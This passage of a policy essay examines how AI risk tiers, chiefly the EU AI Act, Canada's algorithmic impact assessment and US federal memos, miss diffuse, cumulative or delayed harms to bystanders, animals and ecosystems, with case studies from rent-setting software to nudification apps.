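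Lawyers disagree about how much will change. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from another law firm, Taft, says landlords can carry on mostly as before. That may understate the change, because the shared data was the core of the government's complaint, although RealPage can still sell the product.

A similar tool sold in the EU would probably be minimal-risk, because it prices flats and does not assess people. Software that scored the creditworthiness of applicants for the same flats would be high-risk. The high-risk rules would protect an applicant whom that software wrongly rejected, but not a thousand tenants who each overpaid by $70 a month.

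### Finding and extracting oil and gas

Oil and gas companies use machine learning to interpret seismic surveys, steer drills, adjust pumps and predict when equipment will fail. When this software makes a field cheaper to find or helps drain more of it, companies extract fuel that might have stayed in the ground, and customers burn it. The resulting emissions, which are separate from those of running the computers, harm ecosystems and people who live with a warmer climate, many of them not yet born.

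Public estimates are based on a few deals. In February 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help it produce up to 50,000 more oil-equivalent barrels a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Greenpeace's *Oil in the Cloud* (2020) estimated the resulting emissions at more than 20% of Microsoft's annual carbon footprint. Microsoft reported a footprint of about 16 million tonnes at the time, so the estimate comes to a little over 3 million tonnes a year.

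A simpler calculation gives a higher figure. The US Environmental Protection Agency assumes that burning a barrel of oil releases 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At that rate, burning 50,000 barrels a day would release about 7.8 million tonnes a year, or somewhat less if part of the output were gas.

Both figures start from a company's forecast in a press release, and companies have reason to make such forecasts sound impressive. ExxonMobil's Permian output has since grown for many reasons, including its 2024 purchase of Pioneer, a large rival. Working out the software's share of that growth would require data that ExxonMobil holds.

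Extra oil production also displaces some production elsewhere. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) estimated that each additional barrel produced raises world consumption by about 0.6 barrels, because the extra supply lowers the price slightly, which leads buyers to use more and other producers to cut back. At that ratio, the 7.8 million tonnes would fall to about 4.7 million. The ratio comes from a study of a pipeline and depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to price, but any estimate for AI would need a similar correction.

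The benefits are cheaper energy and fewer wasted wells. Similar software can also find methane leaks, which reduces emissions from oil that companies would have pumped anyway.

The Act's infrastructure area covers safety components in gas supply, and its product rules cover some equipment for explosive atmospheres. Software that shuts down equipment before an explosion could therefore be high-risk, while software used to find oil is minimal-risk regardless of how much carbon the field contains.

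### Monitoring animals on intensive farms

Farmers use cameras, microphones and wearable sensors to monitor more animals than any worker could watch closely and to detect illness, lameness or fighting early. This case differs from the other five because the animals that bear any harm also stand to gain.

The technology can detect some signs of trouble in pigs. In *Automatic early warning of tail biting in pigs*, D'Eath and colleagues (2018) hung 3D cameras over pens to measure how pigs held their tails. The system distinguished low tails from others with 73.9% accuracy. Fifteen of the 23 groups had an outbreak of tail biting, and low tails became more frequent in the days before it. Briefer and colleagues (2022) trained a system on 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, and it distinguished calls made in positive situations from those made in negative ones about 92% of the time.

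Livestock monitoring could harm animals indirectly. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) warns that equipment can fail, that stockpeople may spend less time with their animals and that monitoring may entrench intensive systems. If cameras let one worker look after twice as many pigs, a farm has a reason to keep twice as many. More pigs might then live in intensive systems, even if each was healthier than it would have been there without cameras.

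The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Most studies test whether a device detects something, and few track whether the animals end up better off. Even the detection claims often lack independent support. Stygar and colleagues (2021) reviewed 129 commercial sensor technologies for dairy cattle and found that independent researchers had validated only 14% of them. The argument about intensification is plausible, but farms were growing long before they had AI, and separating AI's effect from that trend would require comparing similar farms before and after they installed it.

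Livestock monitoring is minimal-risk because Annex III has no area for farming. In most workplaces, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices, and it classes emotion recognition in many other settings as high-risk. But it defines emotion recognition as reading the emotions of "natural persons", so the high-risk entry doesn't cover a system that does the same for pigs.

### Chatbots and public question-and-answer sites

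People use chatbots to get answers they once looked for on public websites. The best-studied example is Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions and volunteers reply. Anyone can find those replies for years afterwards, whereas a chatbot's answer helps only the person who asked. The harm falls on people who rely on the site's archive, including beginners who search it without posting and programmers who can't or won't use a chatbot.

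del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured the early effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but access was limited in Russia and China, and the model was then poor at advanced mathematics. They therefore compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on Russian and Chinese programming sites and on mathematics forums. Within six months, Stack Overflow's activity had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. The drop was larger for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had more training data. Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, which suggests that chatbots were not simply removing the weakest questions.

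The comparison makes this the strongest causal evidence in any of the six cases. The later figures show a larger decline but are harder to interpret. Users posted about 108,600 questions in November 2022 and 25,600 in December 2024, a fall of 76%. By December 2025 the monthly total was below 4,000, the trade publication DevClass reported. AI probably caused much of this decline, but no good comparison group remains, because models have become very good at mathematics and people in Russia and China have capable chatbots of their own.

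Stack Overflow's question count had already been falling slowly for years before ChatGPT, and newcomers often complained about strict moderators. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity fell on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but not in comparable communities on Reddit. They suggest that stronger social ties kept people on Reddit. If so, chatbots may do the most damage to sites that people visit only for an answer.

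The drop in posts also doesn't measure how much programmers lose. Chatbot users get an immediate answer fitted to their code, and they may well gain more than the archive's readers lose. The harm may come later, when a new programming language has few public answers for people or models to learn from, but nobody has measured this well.

The Act's transparency duties for chatbots have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They protect chatbot users but do nothing for people who read shrinking online archives. Providers of the underlying models have separate duties, but none concerns the websites that lose contributors.

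### Sexual images of real people

Users of "nudification" apps upload a photograph of someone, usually a woman, and receive a fake nude image or sexual video of them. The harm falls on the person in the photograph, who may not know about the fake until it spreads. The chain of causes is short, because a particular user makes a fake of a particular person.

Traffic to nudifier sites is much easier to estimate than the number of victims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the ten most-visited sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They concluded that sexual deepfakes affected 50 members, 46 of them women, but that figure includes members whose names only appeared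 in search results or on pages linking to an app. Manipulated images were online for eight members, all of them women. Eight is the firmer number, and it is still alarming for one parliament. Private individuals may be harder to find by such a search.

Image generators have many ordinary uses, from advertising to medical illustration, and the EU has tried to preserve them. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's text, a provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

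- It intends the system to produce such material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

A general image generator therefore remains legal if its provider takes adequate steps to block such images. Medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms also remain legal if the person consents.

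The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On 2 December, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. It is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

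Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. Nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still accessible on the first day, and the tenth, which is governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent.

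The ban also leaves out purely personal use, which the Act still exempts, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate would normally be dealt with under criminal law, while the company that supplied the app would be liable under the Act.

So the top tier can clearly protect bystanders. It helps that the victim is identifiable and the harm immediate, because a regulator can point to the image, the person in it and the company that made the tool. But victims were just as identifiable in 2024, and that wasn't enough to produce a ban. The original Act, which the EU adopted that year, only required people to label deepfakes, which does little for someone whose classmates have already seen the picture. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports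 that legislators agreed on a ban only after an international outcry over sexual images that people had made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. None of the other five cases has had a comparable scandal, and it is hard to imagine one, except possibly over rents.

| System | Who uses it | Who bears the harm | How well researchers have measured it | EU tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation apps | Drivers | Residents, pedestrians, cyclists | Poorly: news reports, revised traffic counts and simulations that point towards main roads | Minimal risk |
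| Rent-setting software | Landlords | Tenants | Fairly well: models suggest $25 to $70 a month, but adoption is not random | Probably minimal risk |
| Oil and gas tools | Energy companies | Ecosystems, future people, people exposed to climate change | Poorly: estimates rest on a company's forecast | Minimal risk, except some safety components |
| Livestock monitoring | Farmers | Farm animals, which may also benefit | Poorly: studies test detection more than welfare | Minimal risk |
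| Chatbots | Anyone with a question | People who rely on public answers | Well for the first six months, poorly since | Transparency duties |
| Nudification apps | People who upload photos | The person in the photo | Site visits well, number of victims poorly | Banned |

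## Why can a harm that is spread thin or slow to appear escape a risk threshold?

Rent-setting software and navigation apps fall outside the AI Act's high-risk tier because Annex III doesn't list them. A longer list would still miss some harms, because an assessor can measure a large harm in ways that make it look small. The assessor may look at each person's loss instead of the total, examine one system at a time, discount damage that is decades away, or consider only the purpose the provider describes.

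### Small losses that add up

Suppose an AI system costs each of 40 million bystanders €0.50 a year, perhaps by making their journeys slightly slower. The total is €20 million a year, but nobody's loss is significant and most people wouldn't notice it. If fifty such systems affect the same people, the total rises to €1 billion a year, but each person loses only €25, which is still too little to sue over.

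The Act gives no formula for combining probability and severity into a measure of risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare several ways to combine the two. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm E by its severity and adds up the results: Σ P(E) × s(E).

An invented hiring tool that wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year, each of whom loses €50,000 in earnings, does €10 million of harm. By expected risk, it is less harmful than the €0.50 system. But Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a different method, which they call severity-first: the regulator first asks whether a harm is severe, and estimates its probability only if it is. Under this method, a lost job counts as severe but a loss of €0.50 does not, so the regulator never multiplies the smaller loss by 40 million.

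This interpretation rests on the Act's structure, since the Act bans some practices no matter how rarely they would cause damage, and Annex III lists only uses with severe effects. An assessor could still treat €20 million as one severe harm. There is also a good reason to put severity first, because a catastrophe can look minor in terms of expected risk if it is unlikely enough.

Probability is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million harms a third party. The chance of harm is 0.0001% for any given conversation, but the chance of at least one such harm over ten million conversations a year is above 99.99%, and both figures are correct. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers who choose their own definition of probability can pick the one that keeps them in a lower tier. They call this "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under more than one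 definition. A provider could also collect little data and then report a probability of zero because it had observed no harm.

Harms are even harder to add up when the loss isn't money. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights, and it has since published no method for calculating risk. So there is no agreed way to add up 40 million slight intrusions on privacy, or to compare the total with one wrongful refusal of a benefit. Deciding which is worse involves a value judgment as much as a measurement of risk.

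### Why the people affected rarely complain

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. Individual harm wrongfully damages the interests of one identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm damages an interest that society as a whole shares. When the police use a biased facial recognition system, a man they wrongly stop suffers individual harm, and all the people of colour the system misidentifies suffer collective harm. Smuha sees societal harm too, because even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

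The €0.50 losses are a collective harm, so adding them up captures them. In Smuha's view, societal harm is more than the sum of harms to individuals. A critic could answer that the people who value equality are individuals too, so a total that included everyone would include this harm. The disagreement matters less in practice, because assessors seldom count people who never come into contact with a system.

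People could in principle bring these harms to light by complaining or going to court. Smuha describes three problems that stop them:

- **Knowledge gap problem:** People don't know that a system has harmed them, or can't prove it.
- **Threshold problem:** Each person's harm is too small to justify the cost of a challenge.
- **Egocentrism problem:** A person consents to a practice for some personal benefit, although the practice also harms others.

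These problems concern lawsuits, but they also affect risk tiers, because people who don't know about a loss can't report it, and the Commission considers reports of past harm under Article 7. The egocentrism problem applies less to bystanders, whose consent nobody asked for, than to a driver who accepts a navigation app's terms to save five minutes while residents put up with the traffic.

### One system at a time

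Each provider assesses its own system. A scrupulous provider of one of the fifty hypothetical systems might add up its system's losses and report €20 million, but no provider would report the €1 billion total for all fifty. Environmental lawyers call such a total a cumulative effect, meaning the combined effect of many activities that may each be minor alone.

Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for assessing each high-risk system in isolation and ignoring the cumulative or long-term effects of widespread use. That criticism still applies to the final Act. Responsibility for a harm also becomes harder to assign as more organisations contribute to it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A harm may involve components from several companies, several departments of the organisation that uses them, and a network of such organisations.

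Hiring software provides unusually good evidence of a pattern that only appears across organisations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would predict. No employer could have noticed this, because each sees only its own applicants. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

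A total can also hide a harm, as the same data show. Across all applications, the software recommended Black applicants about 90% as often as white applicants, which is above the 80% level that US guidelines use as a warning sign. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of them.

Shared software may not have caused all of the repeated rejections. Someone who plays the games badly will score badly everywhere, and ten human recruiters might also have rejected them. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large US firms, in which rejections looked independent. But the applicants in that study were fictitious, so they lacked the differences in ability that could make rejections cluster. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) expresses doubt that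 using one algorithm across a whole field raises the risk of shutting the same people out.

The vendor could have looked for the pattern because it held all the data, but nobody could have done so if the employers had used ten different vendors. The EU already classes hiring software as high-risk, so adding it to a list would not solve this problem.

### Damage that arrives decades later

Smuha points out that societal harm often appears long after the use that caused it, which makes both the harm and its cause harder to identify. Suppose that irrigation software leads farmers to pump more groundwater each summer, and the wells run dry in 2060. By then the company may no longer exist, and the farmers will have replaced the software many times. Drought and new housing could also explain the dry wells. An assessor in 2026 has the opposite problem, because the harm is still only a forecast.

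Even if everyone accepts the forecast, discounting makes the predicted harm count for less. Economists reduce a future cost by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, so damage of D euros in t years, at a discount rate of r, counts as D ÷ (1 + r)^t today.

| €1 billion of damage | At 1% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| In 50 years | €608 million | €228 million |
| In 100 years | €370 million | €52 million |

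If preventing €1 billion of damage to the wells in 50 years would cost €300 million now, prevention is worthwhile at a discount rate of 1% but not at 3%, even though the damage is the same in both cases. The effect is stronger when a harm is also diffuse. Divided among 40 million people, €1 billion is €25 each, which is worth €5.70 today when discounted at 3% over 50 years.

The AI Act doesn't require anyone to discount future harm, and a provider that never puts a monetary value on harm will never choose a discount rate. But a regulator who compares a rule's costs with its benefits has to choose one, even if it is zero, and the choice depends partly on what people owe to later generations.

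### Ordinary use by very many people

A provider classifies its system by its intended purpose. If the system is high-risk, the provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This approach suits a chainsaw, which is dangerous when it breaks or when someone handles it carelessly, better than it suits a navigation app. One driver on a quiet street does almost no harm, but the harm adds up over ten thousand drivers, even though each is using the app exactly as its provider intended.

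The Act doesn't forbid a provider from considering what happens when everyone uses its system at once, but the provider can accurately describe the system's intended purpose without mentioning those effects.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a similar point about chatbots in their position paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and reasonable, but over months the answers could make other views harder to consider. Testing one answer at a time would reveal nothing wrong. They also warn that repetition doesn't prove harm, and cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Most of the harm they discuss falls on users, but testing for harm to others presents the same difficulty.

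*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research as a whole narrowed toward areas with plenty of data. The users gain, and any loss falls on people who would have benefited from research in the neglected areas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) identifies the same incentive in creative work, where individuals do better with tools that make everyone's output more alike.

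Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain part of the career gap between scientists who use AI and those who don't. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more often cited. Researchers could still be crowding into fewer fields while their individual papers become more original.

### Emergent and systemic harm

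A harm is emergent if it arises from the interaction of several parts and nobody could have deduced it from any one of them. Most recent work on such harm consists of expert judgement. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS built scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare. In one, AI agents that trade electricity each do their job but together keep prices high without any agreement to do so, and customers overpay. The scenarios draw on existing research and show that such harms are possible, but not how likely they are.

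Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that risk tiers fail because they assume a simple chain from cause to effect. Paz imagines a company that divides a hiring decision among several pieces of software and a human reviewer. Each piece falls below the legal threshold, but the combination discriminates. Paz presents this as a recurring pattern but offers no data. Dividing a decision this way would be harder in the EU, because a listed system that profiles people can't use the exemption from the high-risk tier. Paz concludes that better risk categories can't solve the problem. That goes too far, because a law could address the hiring example by treating the whole decision process as one system.

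The fullest account of environmental harm is *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), written at the German Informatics Society. It concerns damage from AI's role in the economy more than from the electricity and water AI uses. One mechanism is the rebound effect. If software makes deliveries cheaper, people may order more often, and the vans may drive further in total. Another is path dependence, in which an industry builds its equipment and habits around a technology and finds it expensive to change course when the damage appears. Schön and colleagues also describe an attribution problem. Researchers may be able to measure the total damage but not how much of it any one model or company caused.

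The assessment draws on a non-systematic literature review and six interviews, two in each of three industries. It presents the interviews as illustrations of its framework, not as empirical evidence for it. It lists rebound effects among the best-supported mechanisms and cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept growing although its systems became more efficient. But a fast-growing company would probably have used more electricity even without the efficiency gains. The assessment gives good reasons to look for these harms but doesn't estimate their size.

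The Act's category of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose AI models, although it seems suited to harms of this kind. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on them. Fifty systems with modest capabilities that each cost people €0.50 would not qualify, however large their combined effect.

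In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object that older and smaller models can also do widespread damage. They propose judging systemic risk by its scale, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether connections between systems let it spread unpredictably. They argue that AI's environmental damage meets all four criteria. They think it also qualifies under the present Act, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. No court has tested this argument, which concerns the resources AI consumes and would not obviously cover damage from oil that a modest model helps a company find.

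### The case for ignoring small effects

Thresholds exist so that regulators can ignore small effects. Every AI system uses electricity, so almost every system has some effect on the climate, and a regulator who counted every remote effect could exempt nothing. As Gasiola and colleagues read the Act, legislators accepted the risks of the lowest tier because regulating them would cost more than it would gain, and the law has to classify systems somehow to avoid burdening all of them. Even Hacker and colleagues, who want a broader definition of systemic risk, accept that legislators may impose duties on only some of the models that pose such a risk. Doing so can spare small firms, give companies a clear rule and let authorities concentrate on the most likely sources of harm.

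Measurement error strengthens this argument. Suppose an assessor puts the loss at €0.50 per bystander but could be wrong by €0.75 in either direction. Across 40 million bystanders, the system could do anything from €50 million of harm to €10 million of good. To be fair, an assessor who counts small losses must also count small benefits. If the same system saves 40 million users €1 each, its benefits are twice its estimated costs, although the people who gain may not be the people who lose.

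These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they don't show that it should apply to each person's loss. A regulator could instead ignore any system that does less than €10 million of harm in total. That would probably exempt nearly every system on the market, and it would still catch the one that does €20 million of harm.

The argument against lowering the threshold is much stronger for cumulative effects. Suppose 10,000 systems each do €100,000 of harm a year. The total is again €1 billion, but any threshold low enough to include these systems would also include a vast number of harmless ones, because nobody can measure such small effects reliably. A tax or limit on whatever the systems have in common, such as their emissions, might work better than moving all 10,000 into a higher tier.

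### What a better list could fix

A better list could help most with harms that are thinly spread but well documented. If economists established that rent-setting software costs European tenants billions of euros, legislators could list it by name, and nobody would have to show that any one tenant's loss was severe. Legislators could also list systems by how many people they reach. The EU's Digital Services Act already puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for AI would have to count everyone a system affects, including people who have never used it.

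Adding a system to the high-risk list would do less about harm from its ordinary use, because the high-risk duties mostly address errors, poor data and weak human oversight. A navigation app could meet all of these duties and still send the same traffic down the same street. To address this kind of harm, legislators would have to write different duties as well as lengthen the list.

When harm is delayed, a list of regulated uses has an advantage over a lawsuit because legislators can add a use on suspicion, decades before anyone could prove damage in court. But they may suspect the wrong uses, and a list doesn't determine how much weight to give damage that is decades away.

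No list of high-risk systems can fix the practice of assessing them one at a time. If Annex III covered all fifty of the systems that cost each bystander €0.50, fifty providers would each assess a harm of €20 million. Somebody would still have to add up those harms, and Smuha proposes that a public agency monitor AI's wider effects. Such an agency might also notice harms from unforeseen interactions, which legislators can't list in advance.

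## Do other tiering schemes count harm to third parties and ecosystems?

Canada's federal government counts damage to ecosystems when it decides how closely to supervise an AI system, and the US federal government did so for about a year. Both governments' rules cover only their own AI systems, and Canada's scoring gives ecosystems so little weight that damage to them will seldom change a system's level of supervision. Rules for the most capable AI models protect third parties more readily, but mainly from sudden catastrophes.

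### Canada's questionnaire

Before a Canadian federal department automates a decision, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's likely effects. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The percentage of those points a system receives determines its level, from Level I (0% to 25%) to Level IV (76% to 100%).

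The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* imposes heavier duties at higher levels. A Level I system needs no expert review and may decide cases without direct human involvement. A human must make the final decision at Level III and above, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

The full list of questions is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). In one, the department rates how a decision could affect "the ongoing sustainability of an environmental ecosystem", on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". In another, it does the same for developing, running and maintaining the system. The questionnaire therefore treats the electricity a system uses separately from the damage its decisions do, whereas the EU's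 planned standards on resource use cover only the electricity use. Two more questions cover whether a decision's effects are reversible and how long they could last, with "perpetual" as the longest option.

The questionnaire lists a commercial fishing licence as an example of a decision. If a department used AI to help decide which trawlers get one, the applicant would be the decision subject and the fish would be a third party, and the department would have to rate the effect on both. This requirement goes further than the EU's high-risk list. But the Directive applies only to systems that help to make an administrative decision about a client, so it would not cover the sonar aboard the trawler. It also would not cover a federal system that times the release of water from a reservoir, because no client is applying for anything.

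Human bystanders get less attention than ecosystems. The Secretariat's guidance mentions effects on "individuals or communities", but the questions about rights, health and money refer only to individuals, and many of the others refer to clients. Departments report scale as the share of their clients the system will cover, so a system covering all 300 applicants for a rare permit gets the top answer, while one covering a fifth of ten million benefit claimants gets the bottom one.

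### How little an ecosystem weighs

The 169 points come from six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |

A system with the maximum points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31%, which falls in Level II, the tool's moderate-impact level. It would need roughly 35 more points from the other areas to reach Level III. The data questions, such as those on personal information and security classification, carry slightly more weight than all the impact questions combined.

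The published questionnaire does not show how many points each answer earns, but completed assessments do. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which covers a system that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits, "little to no impact" on an ecosystem earned one point. If the four possible answers run from one point to four, "very high impact" is worth 2.4% of the total, and the two ecosystem questions together are worth 4.7%. Adding the worst answers on reversibility and duration makes 16 points, or 9.5%, but a system needs 44 points to reach Level II.

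The benefits system also received four points for drawing on several sources of data and another four for connecting to other IT systems. Each of these adds as many points as a very high impact on an ecosystem.

The benefits system scored 30 points in total under an older version of the tool, which had only one ecosystem question. As a rough illustration, if the fishing-licence system had the same answers except that its decisions permanently destroyed a fishery, three answers (on reversibility, duration and the ecosystem) would each rise from one point to four, adding nine points. Full marks on the newer ecosystem question would add four more. The total would be 43 points, or 25%, and the system would stay in Level I.

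The Directive describes the levels differently, saying that Level IV decisions often have effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". The fishery's loss fits that description, but the score sets the level. A real licensing system would probably earn more points elsewhere, for instance because officials use discretion in granting licences. But those points would reflect how officials make the decision, and harm to the fish would still add very little to the score.

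Good administration can also lower the score. A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which are given for consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy. A licensing system with 48 risk points would be in Level II at 28%. The deduction would bring it down to 24% and Level I, even though measures such as better audit trails would not reduce the harm to fish.

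Adding up points stops a department from relying on one favourable answer. Departments must also publish the results, so a journalist could spot a "very high impact" rating even in a Level I assessment. But the total can stay low despite one severe effect if the system's other features are harmless. The Secretariat could prevent this by setting a minimum level, for example by putting any system with a "very high impact" answer in Level III or above.

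### When nobody knows the answer

Departments must answer every question, and if they don't know the answer they must choose the option with the lowest score. This does little damage for most questions, because a department can find out, for example, whether its system uses personal information. But answers about delayed harm often can't be known at the time. If biologists can't predict what thirty years of automated licensing will do to cod stocks, the department must select "little to no impact" for the ecosystem and brief effects for duration, the same answers it would give if it had good evidence that the cod were safe.

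The rule also discourages research. Because unknown effects already receive the minimum score, a study of the cod could raise the system's score but never lower it. A provider under the EU's rules could also benefit from collecting little data, but Canada's instructions build that advantage into the score.

The rule may have a practical purpose. Departments first fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know little about the system, and a high default could push nearly every project into the upper levels. They must repeat the assessment before launch and review it on a schedule afterwards, so later evidence can raise the score if someone is monitoring the cod population. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients or operate in a fast-changing environment. A compromise would be to score an unknown answer as moderate until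 the department has looked into it.

### The US government's two memos

The United States took a simpler approach and named the environment in the definition of its upper tier. In March 2024 the White House office that oversees federal agencies issued a memo known as M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It required extra safeguards for "safety-impacting AI", meaning AI that acts, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, in ways that could significantly affect the safety of any of four things:

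- human life or well-being
- "climate or environment, including irreversible or significant environmental damage"
- critical infrastructure
- strategic assets or resources

Because the second item uses "or", permanent damage could count on a literal reading even if it was small. The memo also listed uses that agencies had to presume were safety-impacting, including controlling industrial emissions and managing industrial waste. Agencies that bought computationally intensive AI services were supposed to consider the carbon emissions of the supporting data centres.

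An agency with a safety-impacting system had to test it, assess its effects, identify the people it would affect most and stop using it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Under the memo's other category, "rights-impacting AI", agencies also had to consult affected communities. That category covered only decisions about "a specific individual or entity". An agency would therefore have had to include people living downstream of a waste site in its assessment, but would not have had to consult them.

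These safeguards were due by 1 December 2024, and the new administration replaced the memo on 3 April 2025. Four months is too short to show whether the memo's mention of the environment changed what agencies did.

The replacement, M-25-21, is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its single upper tier, "high-impact AI", covers systems that serve as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on any of six areas: civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, jobs and similar programmes; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets. None of the six is environmental. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact no longer includes emissions and waste, though it still includes hazardous chemicals.

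Suppose a federal agency uses AI to time water releases from a dam. If a bad release could drown campers, both memos cover the system. If it could kill only the river's trout, the system would have been safety-impacting under the 2024 memo, but it fits none of the headings in the 2025 definition of high-impact AI unless the agency treats the trout as a strategic resource. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the 2025 category as a more generalized standard. That fairly describes its form, since one category has replaced two, but the new category covers less.

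M-25-21 also uses a statutory definition of an AI system that excludes common commercial products with AI inside them. Its two examples are a word processor and a "map navigation system". If a federal agency's drivers all followed the same navigation app down a residential street, the agency could therefore argue that the app is not an AI system.

The newer memo is also narrower in how it treats harm to people. Under M-24-10, agencies had to presume that a listed use was high-stakes if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants generally doesn't meet this test, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM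 reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's result supplies the justification for the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being labeled high-impact. OPM reminds agencies that they can still use tools with that label. But under OPM's interpretation, a US federal agency could use a CV-ranking tool that is high-risk in the EU without the extra safeguards.

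A test based on the AI's role in each decision is especially poorly suited to diffuse harm. If a thousand officials consult the same tool and each makes up their own mind, the tool may never be the principal basis for a decision, but it could still tilt all thousand decisions slightly in the same direction.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Canada and the United States sort systems by use. The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by capability, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risk. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers may sign to help show that they comply.

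Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

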